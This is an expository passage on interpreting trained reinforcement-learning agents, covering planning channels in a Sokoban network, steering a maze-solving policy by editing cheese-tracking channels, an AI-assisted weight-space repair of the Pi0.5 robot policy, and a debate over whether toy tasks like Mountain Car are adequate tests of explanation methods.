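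The agent usually chooses a shorter path because the path's two ends meet sooner, not because it values that path more highly. Although it loses 0.1 points per step, the numbers in the path channels don't fall as a plan gets longer. Taufeeque and colleagues used the effect of meeting sooner to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. They regard the network as an example of a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained model that pursues a goal by searching for ways to achieve it. Whether or not one accepts that term, their account explains how a trained network's weights produce its decisions. Nobody has yet done this for a trained Mountain Car policy that drives well.

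### Goals in a maze-solving network

In Mountain Car, the flag is always at position 0.5 and isn't one of the agent's inputs. An agent that has learned to reach the flag would behave identically to one that has learned to reach position 0.5, so no experiment on the standard task can distinguish them. In a maze where the reward can move, experiments can test whether an agent is heading for the reward or for a fixed position.

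Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that guides a mouse to a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, according to their forum post of the same title. They identified 11 channels that seem to track the cheese, then altered those channels to try to send the mouse to a square they chose. Changing a single number among tens of thousands was sometimes enough. This worked reliably for targets in the upper right of the maze and less reliably elsewhere.

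Mini and colleagues measured success as the probability that the altered policy takes the path to the chosen square, normalised and averaged over all open squares. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, it was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Moving the cheese itself to the square worked better still. Editing the 11 channels should have worked about as well if they were the only route by which the cheese affects the mouse, so the researchers concluded that they had missed some of the mechanism.

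Moving the cheese thus partly replaced a reference solution. It showed that the explanation was incomplete, but not what was missing.

The experiment doesn't show whether the channels represent a goal or just the location of the cheese, because changing either would send the mouse to the same place. Researchers could test this by training an agent to avoid an object and then altering the channels that track it. If the agent moved away from the false location, the channels would represent the object's location rather than where the agent is heading.

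### Repairing a robot policy

The small-network repairs added a few units that took control of a failing policy. In *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, Coelho and Solowjow (2026) tried something similar on Pi0.5, a robot policy with 3.35 billion parameters. Pi0.5 takes camera images and the position of the robot's arms as input, and plans 50 movements at a time. They ran all the tests in a simulator.

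In each chosen task, the robot repeatedly got stuck in the same way. In one, it missed a block with a hammer and froze. In another, the gripper stopped a few centimetres above a bell. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the policy, recorded its internal activity and looked for a pattern that marked the stuck state. It then rewired two almost inactive neurons, one for each arm, to respond to this pattern by adding a corrective movement. Each repair changed about 6,000 parameters and involved no further training.

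The model could try out its edits, unlike in Kundu's Mountain Car test, and the hammer repair took four attempts. To guard against edits that happened to suit the practice scenes, Coelho and Solowjow set a pass mark in advance and tested both the final version and the original policy on the same new scenes.

| Task | New scenes | Success before | Success after | Scenes fixed | Scenes broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
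| Hit a block with a hammer | 200 | 56.5% | 70.5% | 41 | 13 |
| Press a bell | 300 | 87.3% | 96.7% | 29 | 1 |
| Put objects in a basket | 505 | 67.7% | 84.4% | 121 | 37 |
| Move a can into a pot | 200 | 38% | 41% | not given | not given |

The gain on the can task was not statistically significant. A fifth repair, for pressing a switch, had too little effect in practice to reach the final test. The basket policy had already had extra training on its task, so the method can still help after ordinary fine-tuning.

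Two controls support the claim that the corrective movements caused the gains. Random edits of the same size to the same neurons made no consistent difference. Reversing the bell edit, so that it raised the gripper instead of lowering it, increased hovering failures from 4 to 19 in 100 scenes and reduced successes from 91 to 64. Reversing the basket edit made the gripper stop about 5 cm short of the object instead of 3 cm and reduced successes from 70 to 34 in 100.

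The repairs had side effects. After either the hammer or the basket edit, the policy failed in about one in nine of the scenes it had originally completed. The basket edit changed the arm's commands most near an object, but also changed them at other stages by roughly a third as much. On Mountain Car, a plot would show every state in which an edit changes the action, but for a robot that sees through cameras, the only way to look for such changes is to sample more scenes.

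The robot repair is in one respect a better explanation than the Mountain Car repairs, which didn't need anything the old network had learned. The robot has no input that indicates the hammer has missed, so the edit has to use a signal inside the trained network. The edit's success shows that this signal exists, but it doesn't explain why the original policy freezes.

### The dispute over toy problems

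A method that fails on a task like Mountain Car, where the answer is known, should not be trusted where the answer is unknown. Passing is limited evidence that a method will carry over to larger agents, because methods tuned on such small tasks seldom work at larger scale.

The results for SILVER support the critics. It scored well on CartPole and Mountain Car, but its developers dropped its distinguishing step, finding boundaries among Shapley values, after one version on Atari. Linear rules also worked on the small tasks but failed once there were more than two actions. The definition of exact Shapley values still applied to larger agents, but the calculation that made them checkable was no longer practical. Decision trees still matched the agents' scores, but they were no longer readable because they used learned features.

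A stricter test on Mountain Car, comparing SILVER's rules with the known answer, would have raised doubts about the method early, because two of its three published rules for the task never push left.

The critics also argue that researchers who work only on small tasks may never study the things that make large agents hard to explain, and better testing can't fix this. Nobody would have discovered pacing, competing plans or a movable goal on Mountain Car. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a similar divide in research on neural networks generally. Researchers have thoroughly explained tiny networks, such as ones that add numbers, but for large language models they have mostly explained simpler algorithms or the response to a particular prompt.

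The defenders' rule also has exceptions. The causal graphs of Madumal and colleagues predicted a Mountain Car agent's actions poorly, yet similar graphs helped people predict an agent's moves in StarCraft II. A probe for stored plans would presumably find none in an ordinary Mountain Car network, but that wouldn't mean the probe was faulty. Failure on a small task counts against a method only if the task contains what the method is supposed to explain.

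The robot repair is a partial counterexample to the critics' claim, because adding a small corrective path worked in a network with several hundred thousand times as many parameters as Kundu's. But Kundu's best edit brought the car to the flag in every test episode, while the robot repairs clearly succeeded on three of five tasks and caused failures in some scenes where the robot had succeeded before.

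Sokoban and the maze are also toy problems, with exact rules, solutions that a program can check, and layouts that researchers can change at will. They led to new findings because they involve planning and movable goals, which Mountain Car lacks, not because they are realistic. When developing a method to explain memory or cooperation between agents, it therefore makes sense to start with the smallest task that involves memory or other agents, even if Mountain Car is easier to plot.
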